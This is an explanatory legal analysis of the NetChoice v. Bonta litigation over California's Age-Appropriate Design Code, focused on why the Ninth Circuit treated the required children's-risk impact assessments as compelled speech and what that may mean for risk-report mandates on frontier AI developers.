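# NetChoice v. Bonta and whether the First Amendment limits mandatory risk assessments for frontier AI

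## What did California require, and what have the courts decided?

*NetChoice v. Bonta* is a federal lawsuit over the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 (the Design Code), a children's online privacy and safety law. The plaintiff, NetChoice, is a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix. The defendant, Rob Bonta, enforces the law as California's Attorney General. Among other things, the Design Code required online businesses to write reports on the risks their services pose to children, with a plan to reduce those risks. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, held that this requirement probably violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it.

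Lawmakers now ask for similar documents from developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their laws call for tests, risk reports, and a safety framework, which is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Whether the 2024 decision threatens those laws depends a good deal on exactly what California had required.

### The assessment duty

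The California legislature passed the Design Code unanimously, according to *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a later Ninth Circuit opinion in the same case (the 2026 ruling). The law covers for-profit businesses that meet any one of three thresholds listed in the law firm Wiley's *Injunction on California AADC Partially Vacated* (2026): gross revenue above $25 million, adjusted for inflation; buying, selling or sharing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households; or earning more than half of revenue from selling or sharing such information.

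A business of that kind falls under the law if it offers an online service, product or feature "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The statute lists six indicators that children are likely to access a service. Some concern its content, such as cartoons, music or advertisements marketed to children, while others concern only its audience, such as data showing that a significant number of children routinely use it. The Ninth Circuit reads any single indicator as sufficient.

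The duty that matters most here is the Data Protection Impact Assessment, or impact assessment. In the Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) (the 2024 ruling), the judges called it chief among the law's mandates. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report identifying any risk of "material detriment to children" from its data management practices. The report had to address eight matters, so far as they applied:

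1. whether the design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful or potentially harmful content;
2. whether the design could lead to harmful people contacting or targeting them;
3. whether children could witness, take part in or suffer harmful conduct;
4. whether children could become party to, or fall victim to, a harmful contact;
5. whether the product's algorithms could harm children;
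6. whether its targeted advertising could harm them;
7. whether and how it uses design features to increase, sustain or extend use;
8. whether, how and why it collects or processes children's sensitive personal information.

The phrase "data management practices" suggests a privacy audit, and the last item on the list would belong in one. But most of the other items concern what children might see, whom they might meet and what might happen to them.

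Suppose a homework-help site wanted to add a chat room. Its staff would have had to go through the list, write down each risk (such as strangers approaching pupils or classmates bullying one another), and draw up a timed plan to mitigate or eliminate those risks before any child used the chat room. If the Attorney General asked in writing, the company would have had to hand over a list of its assessments, or the assessments themselves. The public would not have seen them, and they would have kept their confidential and privileged status after the state received them.

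A business that breaks the Design Code faces a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $7,500 for each intentional one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Because the penalty applies per child, one negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a business up to $25 million.

The Attorney General had to give notice before suing a business that was in substantial compliance with its duties to write assessments, disclose them and mitigate the risks. The notice had to name the provisions at issue, and the business then had 90 days to cure the violation. A business that had skipped its assessments had no right to the notice or the cure period.

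### Speech that the law orders, and how closely courts look

Compelled speech is a statement that the law makes a person or company produce, whether for the public or only for a government office. Warning labels are a familiar example. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit applied First Amendment review to a California law that required businesses to warn customers that glyphosate, a weedkiller, is a carcinogen. A duty to disclose triggers that review even when the information is purely commercial, but the law can still stand if the government justifies it.

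How strongly the government must justify a law depends partly on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it regulates or compels speech based on its subject or message. Courts presume content-based laws unconstitutional until the government proves otherwise. For example, a town's rule is content-based if it bans election posters from lampposts but allows posters about lost cats. If the town banned all posters from lampposts, the rule would be content-neutral, and a court would apply a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny.

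Commercial speech, meaning speech tied to the sale of goods or services, also gets less protection than political argument or art. A supermarket flyer is clearly commercial because it only proposes a transaction. In harder cases, judges ask whether the statement is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

*Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, is the easiest test for a state to meet of those that come up in this dispute. It lets a state require a business to add information to its commercial speech if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. As in the original case, a lawyer who advertises for clients may have to disclose certain facts about the fee.

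*Central Hudson* review, named after a 1980 case, applies to most other regulation of commercial speech. The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. A city's ban on liquor billboards near schools would have to pass this test.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed this test. The Ninth Circuit quoted that decision in 2024 to explain that a state's power to protect children does not include a general power to decide which ideas they may be exposed to.

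The Ninth Circuit first asks whether a law affects protected expression, then whether it is content-based or neutral, and finally whether it passes the corresponding test. California argued that the duty to write an impact assessment was incidental to regulating how businesses handle data. The 2024 panel held instead that writing the report is speech, that strict scrutiny applies, and that the duty probably fails it. The judges thought the state had less restrictive options, including encouraging companies to offer voluntary content filters, teaching parents and children to use them, and relying on existing criminal law.

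A duty can fall under the First Amendment and still stand, as the same opinion shows. The Design Code requires businesses to provide privacy information and terms of service in clear language suited to the age of the children who use the service. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that this duty compels speech every time it applies, but it lifted the injunction against the duty because much of the speech was likely to be factual and uncontroversial and the lower court had never considered whether the lenient test applied.

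### From the first suit to the 2026 ruling

Every decision so far concerns a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the state from enforcing a law while the lawsuit continues. To get one, a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win on the merits, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of equities favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. California did not meaningfully contest the last three in either appeal, so the dispute there has been over whether NetChoice is likely to win.

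NetChoice sued on 14 December 2022, before the law took effect. Its complaint argued that the law violated free speech, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and the constitutional protection of interstate commerce, that it was too vague, and that it conflicted with two federal statutes, one on children's privacy and the other on platforms' liability for what users post. On 18 September 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman, of the federal district court for the Northern District of California, blocked the entire law. She found it difficult to say whether the Design Code regulated only commercial speech, so she assumed it did and applied the more lenient *Central Hudson* test. She concluded that every provision NetChoice had challenged would probably fail even that test. She also thought the rest of the law could not stand without those provisions, mainly because the 90-day cure period depended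 on the impact assessments.

California appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court decided *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which clarified what a plaintiff must prove in a facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid across its applications and not only as applied to one party. On 16 August 2024, Ninth Circuit judges Milan Smith, Mark Bennett and Anthony Johnstone kept the block on the impact assessment, the mitigation plan, disclosure to the Attorney General and the cure period. They applied strict scrutiny, a more demanding standard than the *Central Hudson* test Judge Freeman had used. They vacated the rest of her injunction because nobody had shown how the other provisions work across all the businesses they cover.

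Back in the district court, NetChoice asked for a second injunction, and the state agreed to a temporary stay of enforcement, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). NetChoice now argued more broadly that a business can't tell whether children are likely to use its service without looking at its content, so the definition of who is covered is content-based and every duty in the law must survive strict scrutiny. Judge Freeman accepted this argument on 13 March 2025 and blocked the whole law again. As a fallback, she also ruled against seven individual provisions. California appealed on 11 April, according to NetChoice's timeline of the case.

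In their ruling of 12 March 2026, the same three judges rejected the broader theory, at least on the evidence before them. California had pointed out that children can use Lyft, Ticketmaster or Venmo. The law might cover such services because of their audience figures alone, without anyone evaluating content, and the Ninth Circuit faulted NetChoice for never directly addressing these examples. The judges also lifted the block on the age-estimation requirement, noting that a business can avoid estimating ages if it gives all users the protections meant for children.

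NetChoice kept part of its victory on other grounds. The panel held that four limits on data use, and a ban on manipulative interface designs known as dark patterns, were probably too vague to enforce. The law limits the use of children's data in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being", and the panel thought those words could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings.

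The Ninth Circuit's 2026 ruling did not decide anything about the impact assessment, a duty that the court wrote "remains enjoined and is not at issue in this appeal". The reasons California couldn't require these reports are in the 2024 ruling.

Both sides claimed the March decision as a win. CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction against California children's online safety* quoted Bonta calling it a "critical win", while NetChoice counts five of six challenged provisions as still blocked. That count seems fair for the six provisions at issue in the appeal, which are age estimation, the four data limits and dark patterns. But it leaves out the duties the state got back, which the 2025 injunction had blocked only because it blocked the whole law.

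### What is in force now

The decision took effect on 3 April 2026, when the Ninth Circuit issued its mandate, the formal order that returns a case to the lower court.

| Part of the Design Code | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, mitigation plan, disclosure to the Attorney General | Blocked | Probably violates the First Amendment (2024 ruling) |
| 90-day period to cure violations | Blocked | Cannot operate without the impact assessment (2024 ruling) |
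| Limits on harmful uses of children's data, default profiling, unnecessary collection, and reuse for new purposes | Blocked | Probably too vague (2026 ruling) |
| Ban on dark patterns that steer children | Blocked | Probably too vague (2026 ruling) |
| Age estimation, or child-level protection for all users | In force | Record too thin for a facial ruling; the district court must look again |
| High-privacy defaults, age-suited notices, signals when someone tracks a child, limits on precise location data, tools for privacy rights | In force | No injunction now covers them; severability still open |
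| Duty to enforce the business's own published policies | Probably in force | Injunction vacated, but without a ruling on the merits |

The status of the policy-enforcement duty, in the last row, is unclear. Judge Freeman blocked it in 2025, and the Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that this part of the dispute was not before it. Yet the court's closing order upheld the injunction only for the data limits and dark patterns and vacated the rest. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes this discrepancy but does not resolve it. Wiley lists the duty among those now in effect, which seems the more natural reading of the order.

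Losing the cure period hurts the businesses that sued, because for now the Attorney General can enforce the remaining duties without first giving a company 90 days to fix violations. The largest threat to what remains of the law is that it could fall along with the cure period. Under California law, a court must ask whether the legislature would have passed the rest of a statute without the invalid part, and if the answer is no, the rest is invalid too. Lawmakers added a 45-day cure period to the bill on 11 August 2022, lengthened it to 90 days on 22 August, and passed the bill only after that. Judge Freeman took the sequence as a sign that the cure period was critical to passage. The Ninth Circuit found this less persuasive because the same rounds of amendment changed much else, including the provisions on age estimation and dark patterns, and it sent the question back to her.

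Little seems to have happened in the case since. As of July 2026, NetChoice's timeline had no entry after 12 March, but it also omits the April mandate, so it may be missing later filings. In March, a lawyer for NetChoice said it looked forward to "making a full showing" against the law. Holland & Knight wrote that month that it was not yet known whether NetChoice would renew its challenge, and that the law might stay unenforced for some time if a new motion led to another agreed stay.

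No court has finally decided whether the impact assessment requirement is constitutional. In 2024 the panel found that NetChoice was likely to succeed, but a full trial record could change the outcome. The ruling still deserves substantial weight. The panel thought the requirement raised the same First Amendment issue for every business it covers, so new facts about particular companies are less likely to matter than they are for age estimation. In 2026 the same judges treated that analysis as settled and started from it when they considered whether estimating a user's age might regulate speech.

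### The other *NetChoice v. Bonta*

A separate suit, also named NetChoice v. Bonta, concerns Senate Bill 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, which restricts addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Techdirt's *NetChoice Sues California Once Again To Block Its Misguided ‘Social Media Addiction’* (2024) covered the filing in November of that year. The surest way to tell the suits apart is by district court docket number, which is 5:22-cv-08861 for the Design Code suit and 5:24-cv-07885 for the SB 976 suit.

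A different Ninth Circuit panel decided the SB 976 appeal in September 2025, and NetChoice (2025) petitioned for a rehearing. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Design Code, says the court upheld SB 976. That slightly overstates the result, since the panel found the challenge to the age-verification provisions premature. The 2026 ruling in the Design Code case repeatedly relies on the decision, which it calls "NetChoice SB 976", for what a facial challenger must prove.

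Individual companies have since brought their own cases. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported that in August 2026 a federal judge again declined to block SB 976, this time at the request of Meta, Google and TikTok. The Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026) reports that a Ninth Circuit argument over SB 976 is expected in spring 2027, and that the three companies sued in November 2026 over the newer Assembly Bill 1709, which bars autoplay and recommended content for users under 16. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

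NetChoice is also challenging a California law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* reports that NetChoice objects to services being forced to act as a mouthpiece for the government. This is also a compelled-speech claim, but it concerns a warning that platforms must show their users, whereas the Design Code required each business to write a confidential report in its own words.

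## Why was writing an assessment held to be speech and not conduct?

California did not dispute that the Design Code required businesses to write assessments. It argued that the Code regulated conduct, namely how businesses handle children's data, and that courts should not apply heightened First Amendment review to writing that was a by-product of that regulation.

Some version of this conduct defense has to be right, because almost every law affects speech somewhere. Companies fix prices by talking to each other, and a bank robber may hand the cashier a note. If words alone were enough to trigger First Amendment review, the government would have to justify its antitrust and robbery laws every time it enforced them. It is hard to decide when a law regulates something else and affects speech only incidentally.

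### Where the conduct defense comes from

The Supreme Court stated in *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949) that a government may outlaw a course of conduct even if people carry it out partly "by means of language, either spoken, written, or printed". A group of scholars who supported California in the appeal quoted this key sentence (Privacy and First Amendment Law Professors, 2023). *Giboney* applies only when there is conduct that the law can forbid in its own right and words are just a means of carrying it out.

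*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) dealt with conduct meant to communicate. A protester had burned his draft card in public, and federal law made it a crime to destroy one. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but only after requiring the government to justify it under a four-part test. The law must be within the government's constitutional power and further an important or substantial interest. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must restrict speech no more than the interest requires.

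In a 1986 case, the First Amendment did not require the government to justify closing a bookstore. A deputy sheriff working undercover in an adult bookstore in Erie County, New York, saw customers engaging in sex acts, and men offered him sex for money at least four times. The district attorney sued to close the building for a year under a public health law on premises used for prostitution. New York's highest court applied the *O'Brien* test and ruled that closure went too far, because an order against the sexual activity could have achieved the same thing without stopping book sales.

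Chief Justice Burger (1986), in *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc*, reversed that decision for a majority of six. He reasoned that every penalty burdens speech in some way. A thief in prison can't speak in public places, and a person who pays damages has less money for political advertising, yet nobody thinks either has a First Amendment claim. He limited review to two situations:

- the law penalizes conduct that has a significant expressive element, such as burning a draft card in protest; or
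- the law applies to activity with no expressive element, but inevitably singles out people engaged in expression.

His example of the second was a Minnesota tax on large purchases of newsprint and ink, which fell almost entirely on newspapers. Prostitution in a bookstore fit neither description, and the owners could sell the same books at another address.

Three justices dissented. Justice Harry Blackmun objected that the First Amendment protects against all laws that abridge speech, including those aimed at something else. He thought closing a bookstore for a year burdened speech enough that the state should have to show it had no less restrictive option. He also warned that the majority had created a loophole for suppressing unpopular books.

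Unlike these three cases, *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), usually called *FAIR*, involved a law that made people speak. As a condition of federal funding, law schools had to treat military recruiters the same as other recruiters. If a school emailed its students about a law firm's visit, it had to email them about the army's visit too. The Supreme Court accepted that this was a kind of compelled speech but called it "plainly incidental" to a regulation of conduct. The law governed how schools treated recruiters, and a school had to send emails for the army only if it sent them for others.

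*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) gives the best-known examples of laws that regulate conduct but can incidentally restrict speech. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, an ordinance against outdoor fires can stop somebody from burning a flag, and antitrust law can forbid agreements to restrain trade. A judge can describe each regulated act (hiring, lighting a fire, restraining trade) without mentioning what anyone says. Speech is involved only because of how a particular person has chosen to act.

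Vermont still lost *Sorrell*. Its law kept drug companies from using pharmacy records to tailor sales pitches to individual doctors, while many other users could have the same records. The justices concluded that the state had targeted particular speakers and their messages. Both sides in the Design Code case therefore cited *Sorrell*. NetChoice cited it because the state had lost, and California did so because the loss rested on that targeting.

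### California's argument

The state's defense in the California Attorney General's *Appellant's Opening Brief* (2023) started from the claim that collecting and selling children's data is an economic activity. Businesses gather the data automatically and in huge quantities, and they make money by using or selling it. The state argued that a law limiting this trade leaves businesses free to say anything they like to anyone, including children.

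California had useful Ninth Circuit precedent. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), home-rental platforms argued that having to check bookings before completing them chilled their speech. The Ninth Circuit asked the two questions from *Arcara*, answered no to both, and treated the ordinance as an ordinary housing and rental regulation. In 2021 it also declined to apply heightened review to a California employment law that affected freelance journalists. The state argued that regulating an industry doesn't raise a First Amendment problem just because its businesses speak.

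On this account, the impact assessment only helped the data rules work. A business had to describe how it was using children's data, how that use might harm children, and what it could do about the harm. Similarly, a restaurant might have to record its refrigerator temperatures. Nobody would call that regulating the restaurant's expression, because the health department's concern is the food.

California also presented the assessment as an incentive, since completing one earned a business the 90-day cure period. The state said a business would not be punished for failing to spot or fix a risk unless that failure broke another part of the law. It relied on *Interpipe Contracting v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit distinguished laws that merely change people's incentives from laws that take away what they need to speak.

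The state did not supply the report's words or require the business to endorse a slogan. No customer would read the report, so nobody could mistake it for the company's public position. The Attorney General might never ask for it, and if he did, it would stay confidential. In *FAIR*, the law schools lost partly because hosting recruiters did not interfere enough with their own message, and California thought a private report interfered even less.

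Finally, California pointed out that governments often demand reports. It cited a 1980 Supreme Court decision and a 1993 Ninth Circuit decision in favor of routine reporting duties. It also pointed to non-profit hospitals, which must assess their communities' health needs every three years and adopt a strategy to meet them. That requirement looks much like the Design Code's duty to assess risks and plan how to reduce them.

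The Privacy and First Amendment Law Professors added that compliance duties of this sort have a long history in privacy law. They listed cases after *Sorrell* in which courts upheld or declined to disturb privacy statutes, including the federal law on credit reports, a Maine consumer privacy law and an Illinois law on biometric data. They feared that the district court's reasoning could upend most privacy law. The warning carries some weight against Judge Freeman's order, which treated nearly every limit on collecting data as a limit on speech. It is less relevant to the assessment itself, because none of those cases, as the professors describe them, was about a duty to write one.

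California's weakest argument is that the Design Code only changed businesses' incentives. The law required every covered business to write an assessment, rather than offering the cure period to businesses that chose to write one. The argument would have been much more convincing if the assessment had been optional.

### How the judges answered

The panel's doubts were already apparent at oral argument in July 2024, as Communications Daily's *Calif. DOJ Argues Social Media Design Law Isn’t Speech-Related* (2024) reported. One judge told the state's lawyer, Kristin Liska, "You're asking them to make a determination, and that's what I'm troubled about." Judge Bennett said the law called for subjective determinations and not only "high-level data analysis". Liska replied that the state was concerned with data practices.

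In its opinion a month later, the Ninth Circuit began with the right to refrain from speaking and added that even a forced disclosure of purely commercial information triggers First Amendment review. It reasoned that the Design Code compelled speech because businesses had to "opine on potential harm to children". The judges concluded that *FAIR* did not help the state because the compelled speech in that case was plainly incidental to a rule about conduct, whereas the "primary effect" of the assessment provision was to compel speech.

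A law school has recruiting emails to send only if it hosts recruiters, but a business could have obeyed every limit on children's data and still violated the Design Code by failing to write its report.

The opinion does not separately answer California's argument that the report carried no message, but the judges' use of the word "opine" implies an answer. The state let each company choose its own wording, but it set the question and required the company to take a position. Liska's own example at oral argument was a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject because of data profiling. The judges thought a company could not say whether this was a risk without first deciding which material about eating disorders is harmful. They also used the example to support a second ground for review, that the law turned businesses into censors for the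 state.

#### Why *Arcara* was little help

The panel cited *FAIR* and *Sorrell* on this issue but did not mention *Giboney* or *Arcara*, and it cited *O'Brien* only in discussing dark patterns. California had quoted the *Arcara* test by way of *HomeAway*, but *Arcara* is a poor fit for a duty to write.

Prostitution triggered the penalty in *Arcara*, and bookselling was affected only because the building was closed. Under the Design Code's assessment duty, the violation would be the failure to produce a written statement, with no separate misconduct that a court could identify as the real target. The bookstore in *Arcara* could also have moved to another location, whereas a business subject to the assessment duty can comply only by writing the report.

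If refusing to speak counted as conduct under the First Amendment, no law would ever count as compelling speech. California could argue that failing to assess a risk is conduct, but refusing to sign a loyalty oath is conduct in the same sense.

*Arcara* fits other parts of the Design Code much better. Suppose the state fined a game company for selling children's location data. The fine might leave the company with less money to make games, which are protected expression. Under *Arcara* the company would have no First Amendment complaint about that effect, because what drew the fine was the sale of the data. (Whether a sale of data is itself speech is a separate dispute, which *Sorrell* did not fully settle.)

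NetChoice could have used Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's concurrence in *Arcara*, which said that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext to close a store over its books. NetChoice (2024) made a similar accusation when it called the Design Code "a direct regulation of speech masquerading as a privacy law". Commentators who liked the ruling praised the judges for seeing past the privacy label. *Compelling Speech, Compelling Censorship* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said that the title "Data Protection Impact Assessment" suggested a benign concern with safeguarding data. But the judges decided that the assessment was speech because of what the provision required businesses to do, and they did not need to find that legislators had a hidden motive.

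#### Bundling with conduct rules

California next argued that the judges should treat the assessment requirement as one piece of the Design Code, which deals mostly with settings, tracking, profiling and the sale of data. The panel replied that a state can't protect a duty to speak from a facial challenge by bundling it with separate provisions that don't raise First Amendment issues.

The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, thought this answer especially important after *Moody v. NetChoice*. He had filed a brief in the appeal and supported the ruling. Goldman argued that *Moody* gives legislatures a reason to pass sprawling statutes, which are hard to attack as a whole because a challenger must account for the full range of what a law covers. Looking at the assessment provision alone removes much of that advantage.

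The judges rejected the idea that speech is incidental to conduct just because both are covered by the same statute, but they said much less about what kind of connection would be enough. Neighboring provisions can still be relevant, because *FAIR* requires a court to find the conduct that the speech is supposed to be incidental to, and that conduct may well be in another section of the statute.

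#### Confidentiality

The panel noted that California had cited no authority for its claim that the First Amendment does not apply at all to a duty to write a report if the report is kept secret. The panel cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) for the view that the First Amendment may apply even when a speaker has to disclose something only to the government. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the Attorney General the names of their major donors.

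The donor case supports the point, though it involved a different injury. People who fear exposure may stop giving to a controversial charity, so the rule burdened their freedom to associate. A company that writes a confidential risk report doesn't lose supporters in that way. The donor case rules out a blanket exception for information that goes only to the state, but it doesn't help much in measuring how much a private report burdens a company's own speech. A closer precedent may be *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* (1968), which the panel cited for its censorship ground. The law there required a film exhibitor to tell the government whether films were suitable for children.

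Confidentiality also protected businesses less than the state suggested. Goldman pointed out that the Attorney General could demand an assessment without a subpoena or any grounds for suspicion. The Attorney General could then use it to argue that the company knew about a risk and did too little, or that it missed the risk because it did the assessment badly.

The judges did give the reports' secrecy some weight when they applied strict scrutiny. They accepted that it might reduce the burden on businesses, which counted in the state's favor, but said it might also make the reports less effective because the public would learn nothing from them about how companies use children's data.

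### Does the "primary effect" test work?

The judges did not explain how to tell a primary effect from an incidental one. California had proposed asking whether a law's goal is to regulate speech or whether its effect on speech is incidental to some other legitimate goal. But nearly every compelled report has some further goal. A state could order newspapers to file a monthly assessment of how their coverage affects public order, and say that the goal was public order. Blackmun's worry about a loophole would then be justified, and the loophole would be far larger than the one he saw in *Arcara*.

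Asking about effects avoids that problem, but the answer depends heavily on how much of the law a court considers. The Design Code contains ten affirmative duties and eight prohibitions, and its primary effect as a whole is arguably to regulate data and product design. The assessment provision is a small part of the law, and by itself it does little except make businesses write and plan.

Courts can't decide whether a requirement regulates speech or conduct by looking only at the statute as a whole. Otherwise, a state could add a clause to its building code that made landlords write essays on housing policy, and defend the requirement as incidental to fire safety. Even the Privacy and First Amendment Law Professors, who supported California and wanted the court to treat the Design Code as economic regulation, said the court could instead go provision by provision and apply commercial speech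 review only where a provision affected speech.

Yet a single provision can be too narrow a unit to analyze. A wage law might set a minimum wage in one section and require employers to record hours worked in another. Read alone, the second section only compels a written record. It would be strange if the record-keeping duty counted as a speech regulation in its own section but not when merged into the same sentence as the minimum wage.

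A better test, which fits the Supreme Court's examples, is how closely the required words track a rule about conduct. The email in *FAIR* existed only because of the rule on equal treatment. A record of hours worked contains little beyond what an inspector needs to check wages. The panel did not frame its test this way, but the result in the Design Code case would probably be the same.

For example, the homework-help site described earlier would have had to cover bullying between classmates in its report, but the Design Code's limits on data use don't forbid pupils from bullying each other. California's own brief supports the same conclusion. If a business could fail to fix a risk without breaking any other provision, the assessment must have covered risks that no other provision addressed. The report on those risks could not be incidental to a conduct rule, because no such rule covered them.

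California's position on severability was also awkward. To save the rest of the law, the state argued that a business could obey other duties, such as signaling to a child that someone is tracking them, without ever having written an assessment, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. But if the other duties work without the report, it is harder to call the report a mere part of them. The judges didn't draw this connection, and it isn't conclusive. A truck driver can obey limits on driving hours without keeping a log, but the log is still a sensible way to enforce them.

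#### Ordinary business records

Payroll ledgers, driving logs and safety records are the hardest cases for the ruling. Its statement that any forced disclosure of information triggers First Amendment review would, read literally, cover all of them. The opinion doesn't discuss the reporting cases that California cited, or the hospital assessments. A court could distinguish the hospital assessments because they are a condition of a federal tax exemption, while the Design Code ordered businesses to write assessments outright. But that distinction would not apply to payroll records, which employers must keep whether or not they receive a tax benefit.

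The panel came closest to addressing ordinary records when it compared the Design Code's assessment with requirements under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. A regulation under that act requires businesses that handle the personal information of at least 10 million consumers a year to publish figures, such as how many people asked them to delete or correct their data. The judges called this "purely factual information" and said it was very different from the Design Code's assessment. They added that a duty to measure and report certain other types of risk to the government "might not create a problem".

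It isn't clear whether the judges meant that such duties would escape review or that they would pass it. The second reading seems more likely, because the remark comes after they had decided that review was necessary, in the part of the opinion about which test to apply. The difference hardly matters for a wage ledger, since the state could easily justify requiring one. It matters more for a document that mixes facts with predictions and judgments, as most risk assessments do. If review applies, a company can go to court to make the state defend the requirement under some test.

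*Arcara* gives regulators some reassurance on this point. Burger repeated the Supreme Court's earlier statement that newspapers must obey general economic laws like everybody else. The examples included labor law, antitrust law and subpoenas. It would be surprising if employers had to obey a wage law but its time sheets counted as a serious constitutional burden. But those examples don't establish that the government can require a business to write down its opinions.

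The Design Code also combined investigating risks with writing about them, which a legislature could separate. Engineers can find out whether strangers can message children in a chat room by inspecting and testing the product, but describing the result and judging how harmful it might be requires words. The panel observed that even a business with no risks to report would first have to look for them, but it treated the investigation and the writing as one duty. It did not decide whether a duty to investigate without writing anything down would compel speech.

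Critics of the ruling think the panel should have divided the assessment further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that had filed a brief for California, complained in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC but Leaves the Rest* (2024) that the judges had focused on the harms involving content and barely considered the others. EPIC counted seven of the eight items on the list as content-neutral, while the judges named five that concerned exposure to harmful content. The judges left open whether a shorter assessment, limited to features that prolong use and to the collection of sensitive data, would survive.

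EPIC's objection is a fair argument against blocking the entire assessment, but it gives less support to the conduct defense, because a report about autoplay or location tracking is still a written statement that the law compels. Goldman read the same opinion much more broadly. He argued that many mandatory risk assessments force website operators and other publishers to give opinions about content, and that all such mandates may face the same constitutional objection.

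## How much of the ruling depends on the harms being harms from content?

The 2024 panel gave two reasons for applying the First Amendment to the impact assessment. The first was that writing an assessment is speech, which would be true whatever the risk. The second was that the duty turned businesses into censors for the state, which makes sense only if the risks come from what people say and show each other. The more the ruling relied on the second reason, the weaker it is as precedent against requiring reports about other kinds of risk.

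### Businesses as censors

The Ninth Circuit wrote that the duty "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". The court was concerned that businesses had to plan to reduce risks as well as identify them. If the risk is that children will see harmful content, the obvious plan is to hide or delete that content. Companies decide what is harmful and act on that decision, so the state never has to ban anything itself.

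The panel relied on *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas*, the film-exhibitor case, and on the Supreme Court's statement in *Moody* that laws curtailing platforms' editorial choices must meet the First Amendment's requirements. California replied that the mitigation clause didn't mention content and only required companies to address risks from their data management practices. The panel answered that the clause refers back to the eight-item list, and that the items on harmful content, contacts and conduct require a company to consider "content or proxies for content".

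That answer is convincing for harmful content but less convincing for harmful contact. An adult who messages a child to arrange a meeting may be committing a crime, and a company that blocks him isn't suppressing an idea the state dislikes. The judges didn't explain why harmful contact should count as a proxy for content.

#### The pupil researching eating disorders

At oral argument, California said a company could analyze the risk of exposure without deciding what material was harmful. A video service assessing that risk for the pupil in the state's example could describe, without giving any opinion, how it records searches, infers an interest from them, and recommends more videos on the subject. It could also count the extra videos. But the Design Code required companies to assess the risk of "material detriment to children", which the count doesn't measure. The extra videos might include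 a doctor explaining treatment, a teenager describing her recovery, and someone giving tips on how to hide weight loss from parents. The company would have to decide which of these harm children, and many people would disagree about the teenager's video. To write its mitigation plan, it would then have to decide which to block.

The judges concluded that neither step was possible without forming opinions about content, and they were right about the law as written. But the example also suggests how California could have avoided the problem. The state could require the service to disclose that it uses searches to recommend videos, or forbid it to do so for children, without anyone judging the videos.

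### Why the panel chose strict scrutiny

California's *Appellants Opening Brief* argued that the Design Code would pass *Central Hudson* review, the commercial speech test that Judge Freeman had assumed applied. The Ninth Circuit rejected that test for the assessment.

To decide whether the assessment was commercial speech, the panel used three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a Supreme Court case about a contraceptive maker's mailings. It found that the assessment appeared to meet none of them:

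- **Advertisement.** The reports were not advertisements.
- **Reference to a product.** Each report was about a particular service, so this factor might seem to favor the state. But the judges said businesses had to go beyond their products and give opinions on "highly controversial issues of public concern", then censor material they found harmful enough.
- **Economic motive.** Businesses had no clear economic reason to give these opinions or do the censoring. Earning money from a service was not enough to make opinions about it commercial.

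The panel compared the assessment with the glyphosate warning, which a different panel had assumed in 2023 was purely commercial speech. A weedkiller company that prints a cancer warning describes its own product, while a company that assesses what children might see online has to comment on other people's speech. The panel cited a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, for the view that commercial speech loses its commercial character when it is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech.

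Only the product factor depended on content. A factory's report to a safety inspector isn't an advertisement either, and the factory may have no economic reason to write it beyond complying with the law. If the advertising and economic-motive factors were enough to decide the question, almost any report to a regulator would count as non-commercial speech. The judges probably did not intend that result, because they had little concern about the privacy figures that California makes large businesses publish.

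The panel also ruled out the lenient *Zauderer* test, reasoning that a business's opinion about how its services might expose children to harmful content is not "purely factual and uncontroversial". Because that opinion is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, the panel had no reason to decide whether the test would apply to an opinion on an uncontroversial subject.

The court then gave two reasons for strict scrutiny. The duty compelled "speech with a particular message about controversial issues", and it made private companies censor speech based on its content. These broadly match the court's two reasons for applying the First Amendment.

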